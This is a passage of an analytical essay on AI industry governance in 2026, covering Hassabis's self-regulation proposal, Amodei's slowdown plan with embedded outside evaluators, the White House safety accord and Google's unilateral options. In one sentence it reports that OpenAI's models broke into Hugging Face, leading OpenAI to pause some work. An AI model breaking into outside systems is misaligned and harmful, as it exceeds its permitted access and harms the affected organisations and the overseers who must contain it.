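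Hassabis's plan quickly won support from Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella, and from David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes regulation. The critics Kahn quoted focused on who would be in charge. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" and would create conflicts of interest. Another analyst, Carmi Levy, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap for an industry bent on racing". Bengio saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met its standards and a precise timetable for making it compulsory.

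FINRA's history partly supports the sceptics. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, though an economic consultancy identified at least 13 that deserved the label. FINRA's former head of enforcement has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. An AI body that depended on Google and OpenAI for money and expertise could easily be as lenient.

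Levy's charge goes too far, because a company interested only in racing would be unlikely to ask for an institution that might one day stop it. Bengio's criticism is harder to answer. Hassabis wrote that compulsory tests "could quickly follow" but gave no date, and he did not commit Google to doing anything before the new body existed. He could have promised that Google would give every new Gemini model to outside testers a month before launch, starting with the next one.

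### September 2026

The argument became more urgent that September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives who believed they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments or rivals to restrain everyone. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected the idea, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

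Earlier in the year Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". But on 12 September he published a plan arguing that even one or two extra years before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent them on safety. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that he asked every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He also wanted the American government to consider waivers from competition law so that companies could legally agree on safety standards. And he asked democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies would not speed up while American ones slowed down.

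Anthropic would start on the evaluators on its own, giving them desks, access badges and company laptops. Altman quickly committed OpenAI to doing the same. Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). By then he was chair of Google DeepMind and no longer ran it day to day, so he may not have been free to promise more. Still, his reported words only endorsed the plan and, unlike Altman's, made no specific commitment.

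Political conditions did not favor a slowdown. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

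On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's post, Google and five other companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the audits include external ones and that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

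The external audits partly resemble Amodei's evaluators, since both let outsiders check a company's claims. But an auditor who visits and reports is less likely to notice trouble than an evaluator with a desk and a laptop. More importantly, a company can satisfy all of these terms while developing AI as fast as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gives Hassabis some of the scrutiny he wanted, but none of the coordination he had made his condition for slowing down.

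### What Google could have done by itself

Google could have slowed its research, delayed a product, published its safety tests on time or lobbied for rules. A rival would have gained very different amounts from each, so the argument about acting alone sounds strongest when "slowing down" means only one thing.

The argument applies best to slowing research. If Google had stopped training better models in April 2023, OpenAI would have continued, and Google would have lost researchers as well as time. Most of the experts Nolan reported on thought no company could credibly stop alone. Based on the race model, the leader might then have felt able to take more care, but few companies would risk their future on that.

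OpenAI offers a partial counterexample. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios, and still released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, in early September. A limited pause by a company near the front is very different from Google giving up the race when it was behind, but it shows that a company can stop some dangerous work for a while without waiting for its rivals to agree.

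A company that delays a product loses customers, revenue and user feedback, but its scientists can keep working on the next model, so it need not lose its place in research over a few weeks. Google had already shown this when it held back Gemini Ultra for nine weeks. In 2026 it postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model did badly on some coding benchmarks, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarised. Google could accept an equally long delay for safety. Hassabis could fairly reply that products pay for the research and so for his influence on AGI, but that argument concerns Google's income, and a month's delay to Gemini would not force anyone else to become more reckless.

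The defence hardly applies to the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google had finished its tests, as it said it had, it could have published the card on the day of release without changing or delaying the model. The card would have shown the public what Google had checked. It would have given competitors little new information, because anyone could already use the model and measure its abilities. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make a race worse was therefore little reason to withhold it.

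Lobbying for regulation gives rivals even less of an advantage, because the rules would bind them too. Companies regularly lobby on their own. Amodei published his own proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wanted an agency with the power to block unsafe models, Axios reported. Companies can also lobby against regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states.

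Hassabis had called for international rules since at least 2018, but he did not publish a detailed plan for an institution until July 2026, more than three years after he took charge of Google's effort to catch up. The Trump administration's dislike of regulation may explain part of the delay, but it does not explain why he published no such plan in 2023, when the White House was asking Google and its competitors for safety promises and he had just signed a warning about extinction from AI.
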